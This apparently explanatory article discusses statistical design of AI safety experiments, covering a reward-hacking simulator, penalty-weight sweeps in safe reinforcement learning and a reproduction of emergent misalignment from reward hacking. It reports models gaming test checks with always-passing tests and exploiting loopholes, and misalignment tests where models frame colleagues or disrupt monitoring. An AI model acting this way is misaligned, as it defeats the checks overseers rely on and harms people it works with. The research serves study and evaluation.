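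One spread is almost four times the other, so pooling them is questionable. But with three runs per reward, a ratio at least this large would occur about 13% of the time even if the true spreads were equal, so we can't tell from these runs whether the bonus made training more consistent. If the noise is the same for both rewards, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.056 would require about 23 runs per reward. At two to three hours per run, that is about 90 to 140 hours of training for both rewards combined, which is feasible for many research groups.

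Zheng and colleagues also used three seeds, but the effect they measured was much larger. The loosest reward in this comparison tested programs only on small inputs, so a correct but slow program could earn full reward. The strictest used all the tests. On hard problems, 17.3% of programs from models trained with the loosest reward ran out of time or memory, compared with 8.7% for the strictest. The standard deviations between runs were 1.3 and 0.9 points. The difference of 8.6 points is more than nine times its standard error, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 11 points.

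The strict reward also raised the share of programs that gave wrong answers or crashed, from 37.5% to 49.0%. This effect is clear too, but the standard deviation was 0.7 points at the loose setting and 3.3 at the strict one. Someone who had repeated only the loose setting would have underestimated the noise at the strict one almost fivefold. The overall share of problems solved was nearly the same for both rewards, at 61.7% and 61.6%, so someone looking only at that score would have missed the change in behaviour.

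Zheng and colleagues trained models at six levels of strictness but repeated only three of them, including the strictest. This is a sensible way to save runs when the outcome changes steadily from one level to the next. They also repeated the experiment with a smaller model (7 billion weights), whose overall scores varied somewhat more between seeds. A smaller model may therefore give a cautious first estimate of the noise, though one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule.

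### Screening recipes before training

Another way to reduce the number of expensive runs is to predict which settings are worth testing. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a simulator that predicts when reward hacking will take over during training. Reward hacking means earning the measured reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. In their main experiment, models solved programming problems and could write the run_tests() function that the reward code ran, so a model could submit a wrong program with a test that always passed. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

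SimHack doesn't simulate the model's weights. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else. The starting values come from sampling answers before training. At each step, the simulator draws answers from these probabilities and updates them by a rule of roughly this form:

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β.

Both α and β depend on the answers just drawn. α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β lets a successful hack on one problem make hacks more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fitted the rule to ten real runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then predicted the onset for eight training recipes on a model with 4 billion weights. They simulated each recipe 100 times to get a range of possible onsets.

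They also trained the larger model ten times with each recipe. SimHack's median onset differed from the median of five real runs by 11.3% on average. When they used the other five real runs as the prediction, the error was 23.5%. A simulation can do better than real training in this comparison because a median of five runs is noisy. The two methods had similar errors in predicting the earliest fifth of onsets, which matter most for safety: 7.9% for SimHack and 8.3% for the real runs.

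Noise also varied widely between settings in the real runs. The error from using five runs to predict five others was 9% for a recipe that presented easy problems first and 45% for one that left the most hackable problems until last. It was zero for a recipe with a lower learning rate, probably because most runs never reached the onset and so were all assigned the last step of training as their value.

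In further tests, Deng and colleagues changed one part of the training setup at a time: the model's size, the number of answers sampled per problem, the learning rate or the order of the problems. The simulator generally predicted whether hacking would start earlier or later, but its curves did not always match the real ones. They then used the simulator to choose four problem orders from a set they had designed by hand. In real training, hacking started 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. This figure overstates the simulator's contribution, because the standard orders included one that put the most hackable problems first, and because they did no real runs with the hand-designed orders that the simulator had rejected.

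A researcher could use a simulator like this to narrow a sweep. If it predicts that hacking will start long after training ends at some settings and almost immediately at others, the researcher can do most of the real runs at the settings in between, where results are likely to vary most. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model. The 133 hours do not include the sampling that Deng and colleagues did to find the starting probabilities. They sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or over a million answers, about 20 times as many as a typical run of the larger model generates.

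The simulator covers only problems from the set it was fitted on and hacks that a detector already recognises, so it can't predict a new kind of hack that a larger model might discover. The tests also did not vary a safety parameter such as the KL coefficient β, and the update rule has no term for one, so a sweep over β would need new reference runs and probably a different rule. Even within its range, the simulator is only useful for choosing which settings to test, and their effects still have to be measured in real runs with several seeds. Some of those runs should use settings where the simulator predicts no hacking, because otherwise nobody would notice if it was wrong.

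## Sweeping the weight on a safety constraint: 2,480 runs on eight tasks

Training simulated robots takes little enough compute that researchers can map the effect of a penalty weight in detail. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained robots at 25 penalty weights on each of eight tasks, then tested two common rules that adjust the weight automatically. The figures below come from the paper's March 2026 revision.

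### From a cost limit to a penalty weight

Constrained reinforcement learning means training under a cost limit d. With J_R for the expected return and J_C for the expected cost, the problem is:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Standard algorithms maximise a single number and have no way to handle the limit. Lagrangian methods therefore move the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

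Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the price of each unit of cost. The term λd doesn't depend on the policy, so at a fixed λ this is the same as training on the penalised reward r − λc. To recover the constrained problem, λ has to adjust as well:

minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of L(π, λ).

If the policy's cost is above d, a larger λ makes L smaller, so the minimisation raises λ. If the cost is below d, the minimisation lowers λ towards zero. At the solution, either the cost equals d or λ is zero. A constraint binds if removing it would change the solution, so it doesn't bind when λ is zero.

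A return-cost curve shows R(C), the best return available at each cost C. Training at a fixed λ maximises R(C) − λC, which happens where the slope of the curve equals λ. In the hand-worked example, the slope between the two routes was 0.5, which was also the switch point. Every point on a straight stretch of the curve has the same slope, so no fixed λ reliably selects a point between the two ends. A λ slightly below that slope sends the policy to one end, and a λ slightly above it sends the policy to the other.

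### Two rules for adjusting λ during training

The simplest rule, gradient ascent, changes λ after each round of training:

λ_new = max(0, λ_old + η(J_C − d)).

The multiplier λ rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under, and η sets how fast it changes. Spoor and colleagues used the OmniSafe software. According to *Lagrangian Methods* in its documentation, a large η or starting λ can lead to low reward, and small values can lead to violations.

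This rule also tends to overshoot. Suppose the cost starts above the limit. λ keeps rising until the cost has come down to d, so λ is at its highest just when no more pressure is needed. The cost then falls too far, λ declines, and the cycle can repeat. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a standard problem in control engineering and applied the standard remedy, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

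λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × D).

Δ is the current excess, J_C − d. I is the running total of past excesses, which can't go below zero. D is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The Δ term reacts immediately, the I term removes any lasting excess, and the D term responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is essentially gradient ascent.

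In a test with a four-legged robot, Stooke and colleagues found that gradient ascent also stopped oscillating when K_I was large enough, but returns then fell because λ swung between extremes. Adding the proportional term reduced the oscillations over a wide range of K_I and kept returns high. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that both rules still oscillate and often break the limit. They propose a different controller that reduced violations by up to 74%.

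### The design, and what λ means in it

Spoor and colleagues used four navigation tasks, in which a simple robot moves around hazards, and four velocity tasks, in which a walking or running robot has to obey a speed limit. They trained PPO for 35 million steps per run, with ten seeds at each of 25 fixed values of λ from 0.1 to 10. From the resulting curves they chose, for each task and cost limit, the fixed λ that should just meet the limit. They then trained with that λ, with gradient ascent and with PID, at two limits per task. The total was

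8 tasks × (25 fixed values + 3 methods × 2 limits) × 10 seeds = 2,480 runs.

The limits were 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for velocity. Each result is an average over the last 5% of training.

A single range of λ would normally make little sense for tasks this different. Under a limit of 25, returns were around 3,100 in Walker2d, a walking task, and around 5 in Point Button, a navigation task. A penalty weight that barely affects the first could overwhelm the second. Spoor and colleagues therefore used a rescaling from Stooke and colleagues, which applies to the gradient, the direction in which each update moves the policy's weights:

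update direction = (1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C, where u = λ/(1 + λ) and β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖.

The factor β scales the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so u, the cost gradient's share of the update, is 9% at λ = 0.1, 50% at λ = 1 and 91% at λ = 10 on every task. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied a task's rewards by 0.1 or 10, training changed greatly without this gradient rescaling and stayed almost the same with it.

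The drawback is that a fixed λ no longer sets a fixed penalty. The penalty per unit of cost is now λβ, and β changes during training, so anyone who uses this rescaling should log β along with λ. With exact gradients, the reward term would always be larger than the cost term when λ was below 1, and training would keep raising the return however high the cost. The cost term would always be larger when λ was above 1, so every task would show a sudden switch at λ = 1. Real gradient estimates are noisy, which blurs the switch.

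### Curves with different shapes

The return-cost curves differed in shape across tasks. In Point Circle, where the robot earns reward by circling, the return dropped steeply once the cost was held below about 20 and hardly changed above that. In Point Button, the slope was roughly constant. In Hopper, which uses a one-legged robot, the curve was steep below a cost of 25, flatter between 25 and 300, and steep again above 300. A cost limit of 25 can therefore be much more demanding on one task than on another.

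Slopes in raw units are hard to compare between tasks. Spoor and colleagues describe the velocity tasks as more restrictive because their curves are steeper, but also note that returns and costs on those tasks are on a different scale. Multiplying a task's rewards by ten would make its curve ten times steeper without making the limit any harder to meet. Dividing each axis by the value from unconstrained training would avoid this problem.

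The curves are also averaged over seeds and smoothed across values of λ, which can make a sharp drop appear in the wrong place. On Point Circle, the runs with a fixed λ chosen for a cost limit of 25 had an average cost of 4.8 and a return of 45.2, while PID had a cost of 23.4 and a return of 46.1. These runs don't show a steep loss of return below a cost of 20, so most of the drop may occur at costs below 5.

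The same thing happened on other tasks. At a limit of 25, the chosen fixed λ gave an average cost below 7 on five of the eight tasks, while gradient ascent ended between 19.9 and 27.8 on all eight. Spoor and colleagues attribute the deviations to smoothing. Another possible cause is that cost falls so abruptly as λ rises that hardly any fixed value gives a cost near 25, whereas an adaptive rule can hold the cost there by raising and lowering λ. Either way, the fixed λ was meant to represent the best achievable result in the comparison, and it did so poorly.

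Tomilin and colleagues varied the limit directly in CRAX. They trained PPOLag, which uses gradient ascent on λ, at limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it, as we would expect if the curve of reward against cost flattens at higher costs.

### Which method is best depends on the limit

For each task and limit, Spoor and colleagues picked the method with the highest average return among those whose average cost met the limit. Gradient ascent won seven of the 16 comparisons, PID six and the fixed λ two. No method met the limit in the remaining comparison, Point Goal at 25. Walker2d was the only task with the same winner at both limits.

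Some of these changes are small enough to be noise. In Hopper at a limit of 400, PID beat gradient ascent by 1,713 to 1,683, but the difference of 30 has a standard error of about 67. Other changes are too large to be chance. In Point Goal at a limit of 10, gradient ascent had a cost of 9.1 ± 2.5 and PID had a cost of 27.5 ± 2.1 (± one standard deviation across seeds).

That failure may be due more to the controller's settings than to PID itself. By the formulas above, when the cost exceeds the limit by 10, gradient ascent with η = 0.035 adds 0.35 to λ at each update, while PID's integral term with K_I = 0.0001 adds only 0.001. At that rate, raising λ by 1 would take 1,000 updates, and a whole run had about 1,750. K_P was also 0.0001, compared with 0.25 and 1 in the experiments by Stooke and colleagues, although the two implementations may scale costs differently. Spoor and colleagues list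 the use of a single PID configuration as a limitation.

### Average costs within the limit, runs outside it

| Task and limit | Measure | Fixed λ | Gradient ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, 25 | Return | 23.8 ± 0.9 | 22.8 ± 1.9 | 24.7 ± 0.7 |
| | Cost | 25.5 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 0.6 | 30.8 ± 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | Return | 2,862 ± 67 | 2,746 ± 541 | 2,965 ± 87 |
| | Cost | 4.8 ± 3.0 | 22.3 ± 15.1 | 16.8 ± 28.3 |
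| HalfCheetah, 400 | Return | 4,089 ± 1,972 | 2,940 ± 534 | 3,366 ± 818 |
| | Cost | 284 ± 428 | 315 ± 191 | 387 ± 62 |

PID won on HalfCheetah, a running task, at a cost limit of 25. Its average cost of 16.8 is within the limit, but the standard deviation is 28.3, so at least one of the ten runs must have broken it. If every run had a cost C between 0 and the limit d, C² would never be more than dC. With an average cost of M, the average of C² would be at most dM, so the variance would be at most M(d − M). Here that gives a standard deviation of at most about 12.

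The average and standard deviation can't show how many runs failed. Nine runs at about 8 and one at 97 would give these figures, but so would six runs at 0, three at 26 and one at 90. The first pattern suggests that failures are rare, while the second suggests that the method breaks the limit in 40% of runs. Applying the same test to all 15 winners shows that at least six had a run over the limit.

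Unsafe runs can even help a method rank first. On HalfCheetah at a cost limit of 400, the fixed λ had the highest return and an average cost of 284 ± 428, which would fit seven runs near 20 and three near 900. Its return would roughly fit seven runs at 2,800 and three at 7,000. If the three high-return runs were also the ones that broke the speed limit, they raised the average return enough to make this the best method that met the cost limit on average. On Point Goal, gradient ascent did not qualify as safe because its average cost was half a unit over the limit, although its runs were very consistent.

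Plots should therefore show a point for every seed, and tables should give the share of seeds within the limit. Even if all ten seeds stayed within it, that would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. Spoor and colleagues ask whether researchers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. PID's costs on Point Circle had a standard deviation of 6.6. If costs followed a bell curve with that spread, they would have to average about 16.5 for 90% of runs to stay under 25.

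The size of violations matters as well as their number. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, split the average excess into two factors:

average excess = share of episodes over the limit × average excess in those episodes.

On a task with a four-legged robot, their new method went over budget in 18% of episodes and the older one in 36%. The new method's violations were twice as large, so both methods had an average excess of about 2.2. *Saute RL* (2022) also shows how averages over episodes can mislead. On a task with a simulated car, it reports a mean cost of 13.7 for a PID method, but 10% of episodes had a cost of 48 or more.

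### Limits that don't bind

On two of the CRAX tasks, unconstrained PPO already met the cost limit of 25. Its cost was 20.2 on Humanoid Height, where a robot has to move under a low ceiling, and 15.0 on Walker Pathway, where it has to step between hazards. All the safety methods could therefore meet the limit without reducing cost. At the next difficulty level of Humanoid Height, which has a lower ceiling, PPO's cost was 52.1, so the safety methods had to reduce it to meet the same limit.

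The methods' results still differed. On Humanoid Height, PPOLag had a reward of 2,793 at a cost of 6.4, while PPO had a reward of 5,230. PPOLag's λ starts at zero and should stay there while the cost is under the limit of 25, which would make it behave like PPO. One possible explanation is that the code compares the cost per step with 25 divided by the full episode length. An episode that ends early because the robot falls can exceed that rate even if its total cost is below 25. Logging λ would show whether this happened. If λ stayed at zero, the difference must come from somewhere else, such as the seeds or another part of the code.

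An unconstrained run is the easiest way to find out whether a limit binds. Stooke and colleagues included such runs to confirm that the robot could not meet their limits trivially. The 25 fixed values in the study by Spoor and colleagues start at λ = 0.1 and don't include zero. Adding zero would have taken 80 more runs, an increase of 3%.

### Violations during training

Final results also don't show whether a method broke the limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods through training on Humanoid Velocity, where a humanoid robot has to obey a speed limit. All four ended within the limit, but three had broken it earlier. The exception, FOCOPS, barely learned to move and earned a reward of 228, compared with 2,443 for PPOLag.

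They measured the violations over T training steps as

V = (1/(dT)) ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt,

where C(t) is the average episode cost after t steps. A value of 0.5 means that the cost was over the limit by half the limit on average, counting times when it was within the limit as zero. P3O had a value above 1 on Humanoid Velocity, so its average excess was more than 25 per episode, although its final cost was 19.3. PPOPID, which adjusts λ with a PID controller, had fewer violations than PPOLag on every task where either broke the limit. Their similar final results concealed this difference.

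V has to be calculated for each run before averaging. If two runs have costs of 10 and 40, their average is exactly 25 and shows no violation, but the average of the two excesses is 7.5. Violations in a simulator harm nobody, so V matters more for a physical robot that learns on the job and damages real things while it trains.

### Choosing the range, the limits and the rule

It is sensible to start with unconstrained runs, which measure the agent's cost without a limit, and then sweep λ coarsely to see how return and cost change. The next step is to choose at least two limits below the unconstrained cost, one where the curve is steep and one where it is flatter. Very low limits need care. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that with a limit close to zero, agents often either fail to improve or exceed it anyway,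 since an episode may contain thousands of steps and a violation at any of them counts.

Values of λ should be spaced by ratio because a change from 0.1 to 0.2 can matter as much as a change from 5 to 10. Spoor and colleagues spaced their 25 values evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each was about 21% larger than the one before, with 12 below 1 and 12 above. Equal steps of about 0.41 would have put only three values below 1. If the cost is still changing at either end of the range, the sweep should continue in that direction.

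Researchers should also fix the rule for choosing a value in advance, as they would the margin in an equivalence test. Kwon and colleagues give a good example in their study of a model that adapts to a new task using its record of earlier episodes, without changing its weights. Their method makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, and λ controls how strongly. The method adjusts λ between episodes, up to a maximum. To set that maximum, they tried eight fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks only. They chose the largest value up to which the average final return stayed above 75% of the return at λ = 0. This gave a maximum of 1 in a grid world and 10 or 30 in the other four environments.

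The words "up to which" exclude a high value that happens to do well after lower ones have failed. The rule limits only the loss of return, so it does not ensure that a larger λ is safer. On two navigation tasks, the share of episodes over budget sometimes rose with λ, in one case within the chosen range.

Kwon and colleagues used a second rule to choose a fixed λ to compare with their adaptive one. They took the value with the fewest violations among those whose return was not clearly below the return at λ = 0. On one task no value qualified, so they used the one that came closest. It is better to specify such a fallback in advance. This rule also becomes more lenient as the results get noisier, since a large loss of return is then less likely to be "clear". The 75% rule is less prone to this problem because its threshold doesn't change.

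### What a full curve costs

Each run in the study by Spoor and colleagues took about 23 core-hours, so all 2,480 took about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core computer. The curves account for 2,000 of those runs. A coarser sweep would show their general shape with much less computation. Seven values from 0.1 to 10, each about 2.2 times the last, with three seeds at each, would need 168 runs across the eight tasks, or about 3,900 core-hours. The researcher could then add values and seeds where the cost crosses the limit. A coarse sweep would be most likely to miss narrow features such as a sudden switch. A faster simulator also helps. Tomilin and colleagues completed their full set of CRAX evaluations in two weeks on one GPU.

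Other researchers can reuse a published curve to choose limits, but it describes one algorithm with one set of tuning choices. In a preliminary test of another algorithm, SAC, on Point Circle, with 15 values and five seeds, Spoor and colleagues got a curve with a less favourable trade-off. A change in tuning, such as the lower clip parameter in CRAX, could also move much of a curve upwards. Spoor and colleagues caution that a steep curve means only that safety takes away more of the return, not that the task is hard to learn.

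They recommend two or three limits for each task, such as 15 and 40 for Point Goal and 5 and 400 for Walker2d. They did not compare the update rules at most of these limits, so it is still unknown how gradient ascent and PID perform there. They offer the training curves of individual seeds on request. A file with the final return and cost of all 2,480 runs would be smaller than a megabyte and would show how many HalfCheetah runs broke the limit.

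## Sweeping the KL penalty: the UK AI Security Institute's reproduction of misalignment from reward hacking

The language-model counterpart of the penalty weight λ is β, the weight on the KL penalty. A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, swept β while trying to reproduce a result from the AI company Anthropic. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reported that models which learned reward hacking in Anthropic's coding environments also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. If this effect is general, a loophole in a programming exercise can affect a model's behavior everywhere else.

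Outside researchers could not rerun the experiment because they did not have the weights of Anthropic's models or the details of its training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it with open models, environments and software. Their models usually learned to hack, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, later found hacking without the wider misalignment.

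### What β changes

With a KL penalty, training maximises

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)].

Here y is an answer sampled from the policy π, R(y) is its reward, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. If the trained model gives an answer a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.1, that answer contributes log 4, or about 1.4, to the average. The penalty is zero when the two models are identical.

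For a single prompt, it is possible to work out the best policy exactly. Setting the derivative for each answer's probability to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

If a hack earns 1 more reward than an honest attempt, training to this optimum multiplies the odds of hacking by e^(1/β). Suppose the reference model hacks in one answer out of 1,000 and all its honest attempts fail. At β = 0.2, the best policy hacks 13% of the time. At β = 0.1 it hacks 96% of the time, and at β = 0.02 it hacks almost always. The rate passes 50% when β falls to about 0.145.

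The main sweep by Golechha and colleagues used β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02, all far below that point. Their algorithm probably rescales rewards, so the exact numbers don't carry over, but a penalty this small would probably not stop a model from hacking if training lasts long enough. It can still affect how quickly the model learns to hack and how the rest of its behaviour changes during training.

Even with β set to zero, limits on each update, such as PPO's clip parameter, still slow the model's drift from its starting point.

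### Why Gao and colleagues needed a second reward

An earlier sweep over β, in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), shows that the training reward can be misleading. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. A language model trained against a reward model for too long learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly, so the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

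Measuring this decline normally takes many human ratings. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They trained the language model only against a proxy, but could score its answers with the gold model at any point.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

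R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. (The paper writes them as α and β, but this β is not the penalty weight.) The derivative is a − b log d − b, so the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). It falls back to zero at e times that distance. Since the KL divergence is d², the model loses its whole improvement by the time the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same form also fits methods that learn from preference data without a separate reward model. In that paper, GPT-4's preferences took the place of the gold score.

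Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty. At any given distance from the starting model, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but their gold scores were not measurably better. Judged by the proxy alone, the penalty would seem to make training more efficient. The gold score depended only on the distance, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training early. Because the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, the researchers set the penalty coefficient β to zero in all their other experiments. They also warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to other training settings.

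This suggests plotting the results of any β sweep against the measured KL divergence as well as against β. If runs with different penalties fall on one curve, β affects the results only through how far the model moves from the reference model, and stopping a run without a penalty at the same distance should have the same effect. If they fall on different curves, the penalty is also changing something other than distance. The plot also checks whether the penalty works, since the KL divergence should shrink as β rises. The incorrectly differentiated penalties that Tang and Munos described would fail this check.

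KL divergence does not measure safety, however. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model increase it without affecting either reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

### Two ways to teach the hacks

Golechha and colleagues used competitive programming problems to train four models: Olmo 3 with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion and 120 billion. They deliberately left three loopholes that let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. They also removed the easier problems, so that even Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the rest. An answer earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for putting its reasoning in the right format.

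Like MacDiarmid and colleagues, they taught the models about the loopholes in two ways. In the prompted route, which the β sweep used, the instructions described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In the document route, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic news articles, research papers and blog posts that described the hacks. The models then had some ordinary instruction training, followed by reinforcement learning with no mention of the hacks in the prompt. The main runs on this route used β = 0 and two seeds per model.

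The sweep covers different values of β but has no reported repeats. The only reported repeats come from the document route, at a single β, so readers have to judge differences between values of β using noise measured on models that were trained differently.

Golechha and colleagues logged the hacking rate, the KL divergence from the reference model, and the ratio between the probabilities used in sampling and in training. They also searched the models' reasoning automatically for words related to hacking. Their published figures plot hacking and misalignment but not the KL divergence, so they don't show how far the models moved from the reference model at each β.

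To check whether the documents had taught the models about the hacks, the researchers asked general questions about reward hacking. Models trained on the documents mentioned the specific hacks 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. Before reinforcement learning, the trained models still rarely used the hacks unless a prompt encouraged them to.

### Frequent hacking and uneven misalignment

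In the prompted route, all four models learned to hack at most values of β. In the document route, both Olmo models learned to hack with both seeds, but the GPT-OSS models never did, so their runs in that route can't be used to test whether hacking causes wider misalignment.

The main measure of misalignment is the malign generalisation score, an average over several tests. The table gives this average and the scores on the two tests that contribute most to it. As their names suggest, Frame Colleague tests whether a model will frame a colleague, and Monitor Disruption tests whether it will disrupt monitoring. The prompted rows show the runs the researchers picked as the most misaligned, so they overstate the typical level of misalignment.

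| Route | Model | β | Seed | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Olmo 7B | 0 | One run | 18% | 1% | 4.0% |
| Prompted | Olmo 7B | 0.02 | One run | 18% | 2% | 4.3% |
| Prompted | Olmo 32B | 0 | One run | 27% | 7% | 6.4% |
| Prompted | GPT-OSS 20B | 0 | One run | 4% | 18% | 4.1% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B | 0 | 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B | 0 | 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
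| Documents | Olmo 32B | 0 | 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B | 0 | 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Runs with similar average scores can differ widely on individual tests. In the prompted route, Olmo 7B at β = 0 and GPT-OSS 20B have almost the same average, but one scores high on framing a colleague and the other on disrupting monitoring. In the document route, the two seeds of Olmo 7B differ by 26 percentage points on Frame Colleague, but their averages differ by only 2.8 points, partly because the second seed scored higher on every other test.

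Even the level of the average is hard to interpret. Golechha and colleagues started with six tests and excluded two, for reasons described below, but the excluded tests still seem to count as zeros. In all 12 published rows, the reported average equals the sum of the four remaining scores divided by six. Dividing by four would raise the highest average in the table from 12.8% to 19.3%. Dividing by six doesn't change the ranking of the runs, but it makes every model look one-third less misaligned and would distort any comparison with averages from another paper.

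The 26-point gap between seeds is too large to come from sampling answers alone. All the Frame Colleague scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 answers per model. With that many answers, the difference between the scores of two equally misaligned models would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Where a setting had only one training run, the error bars in the researchers' figures can't include variation between runs.

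The two Olmo 7B rows from the prompted route raise another problem. One of the researchers confirmed in a reply to a reader that this model had not learned to hack at β = 0. If the first row describes that run, a model that never learned to hack framed a colleague as often as the model at β = 0.02, which did learn. The reader reported that Olmo 7B reached a 100% hacking rate within 300 steps in their own training. In a separate pair of Olmo 7B runs, where the prompt also demanded faithful reasoning, hacking rates were similar at β = 0 and 0.02, according to the caption. The failure in the main sweep was therefore probably specific to that run, not an effect of removing the penalty. A run identifier on every table row and plotted curve would make clear which results belong together.

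For comparison, Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, which earlier research had found to cause emergent misalignment. This raised the average score by only about 4 points, so an average of 6% after reward hacking is not obviously small for this model.

### A baseline that matches in only one respect

To separate the effect of hacking from the effect of reinforcement learning in general, the researchers trained baselines with the loopholes closed, so that the models could earn the main reward only by solving the problems. In the prompted route, all the baselines used β = 0.02. They match the hacking runs at 0.02 except for the loopholes, but the hacking runs at 0 and 0.005 differ from them in both β and the loopholes.

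Let M be the misalignment score, with loopholes open or closed. Comparing an open run at β = 0 with the published baseline gives

M(open, 0) − M(closed, 0.02) = [M(open, 0) − M(closed, 0)] + [M(closed, 0) − M(closed, 0.02)].

The first bracket is the effect of the loopholes, which the researchers want to measure. The second is the effect of removing the penalty from a model that can't hack. This second effect might not be zero, because a model without a penalty can move further from its starting point and may lose some of its earlier safety training. In the document route, where the baseline had the same reinforcement learning set-up as the hacking runs, Olmo 7B's baseline drifted slightly towards misalignment. This made the increase from hacking less clearly significant, even though one of that model's seeds had the highest score in the table.

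Three of the four prompted rows in the table have β = 0, so this problem affects most of the highlighted results. A closed run at β = 0 for each of the four models would fix it, and matching all three values of β would take eight extra runs. With those runs, the researchers could also subtract the right baseline at each value and see whether β changes the effect of hacking.

Using the same β and number of steps may still not make the baseline comparable to the hacking run. The training code skips any group of answers that all earned the same reward, since comparing them teaches the model nothing. Suppose a model honestly solves 1% of the problems and answers each one 16 times. With the loopholes closed, all 16 answers fail in about 85% of groups, so their rewards can differ only through the small formatting reward. Once a model with open loopholes hacks half the time, almost every group contains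 both passes and failures. The hacking run therefore gets many more useful updates than the baseline, and any side effect of updating the model a lot could look like an effect of hacking. Logging the number of updates that were not skipped and the final KL divergence could reveal this. Giving the baseline easier problems would make the amount of learning more similar, but the two runs would then use different data.

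### The two routes differ in more than the documents

The prompted and document routes are also hard to compare. On Frame Colleague, Olmo 7B scored 18% at β = 0 in the prompted route and averaged 52% over two seeds in the document route. Either the documents or the starting model could explain the difference. The prompted run started from the developers' own instruction-trained model, while the document runs started from an earlier checkpoint and had only a short instruction stage. Golechha and colleagues also increased the group size and loosened a limit on updates in the document route, because the models otherwise didn't explore enough to find the hacks.

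Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, the Institute's team found that training on the documents raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning. Comparing a hacking run with the original model would therefore misattribute this increase to hacking. The right baseline for each run is the same model after training on the documents and instruction training, tested with the same judge.

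A misconfiguration created a third condition, in which some models that had trained on the documents also received the prompts from the prompted route. All four models learned to hack, and Olmo 7B's two seeds scored 44% and 71% on Frame Colleague. GPT-OSS 120B had a significantly lower misalignment score than the models used for comparison. Golechha and colleagues reported this condition separately and explained how it arose, which is much better than discarding it or presenting it as planned.

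The accidental runs used both documents and prompts, so they look like the missing cell of a two-by-two design with documents, prompts, both or neither. Olmo 7B averaged 57.5% with both, only 5.5 points above its average with documents alone, and each average comes from seeds that differ by more than 25 points, so there is no sign that adding the prompt mattered for this model. Recording the full text of each prompt would reveal a mistake like this in the first few episodes, which is especially useful when an AI system runs the experiments, as Claude Opus 4.6 did for most of this project.

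### Testing a remedy where there is little to remedy

MacDiarmid and colleagues had also studied inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable, or even asking it to hack. The idea is that a model that hacks with permission is less likely to learn that it is the kind of model that breaks rules. Golechha and colleagues tried this on Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, ranging from a request to hack to a warning that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack with all six, fastest when asked to and slowest when told not to.

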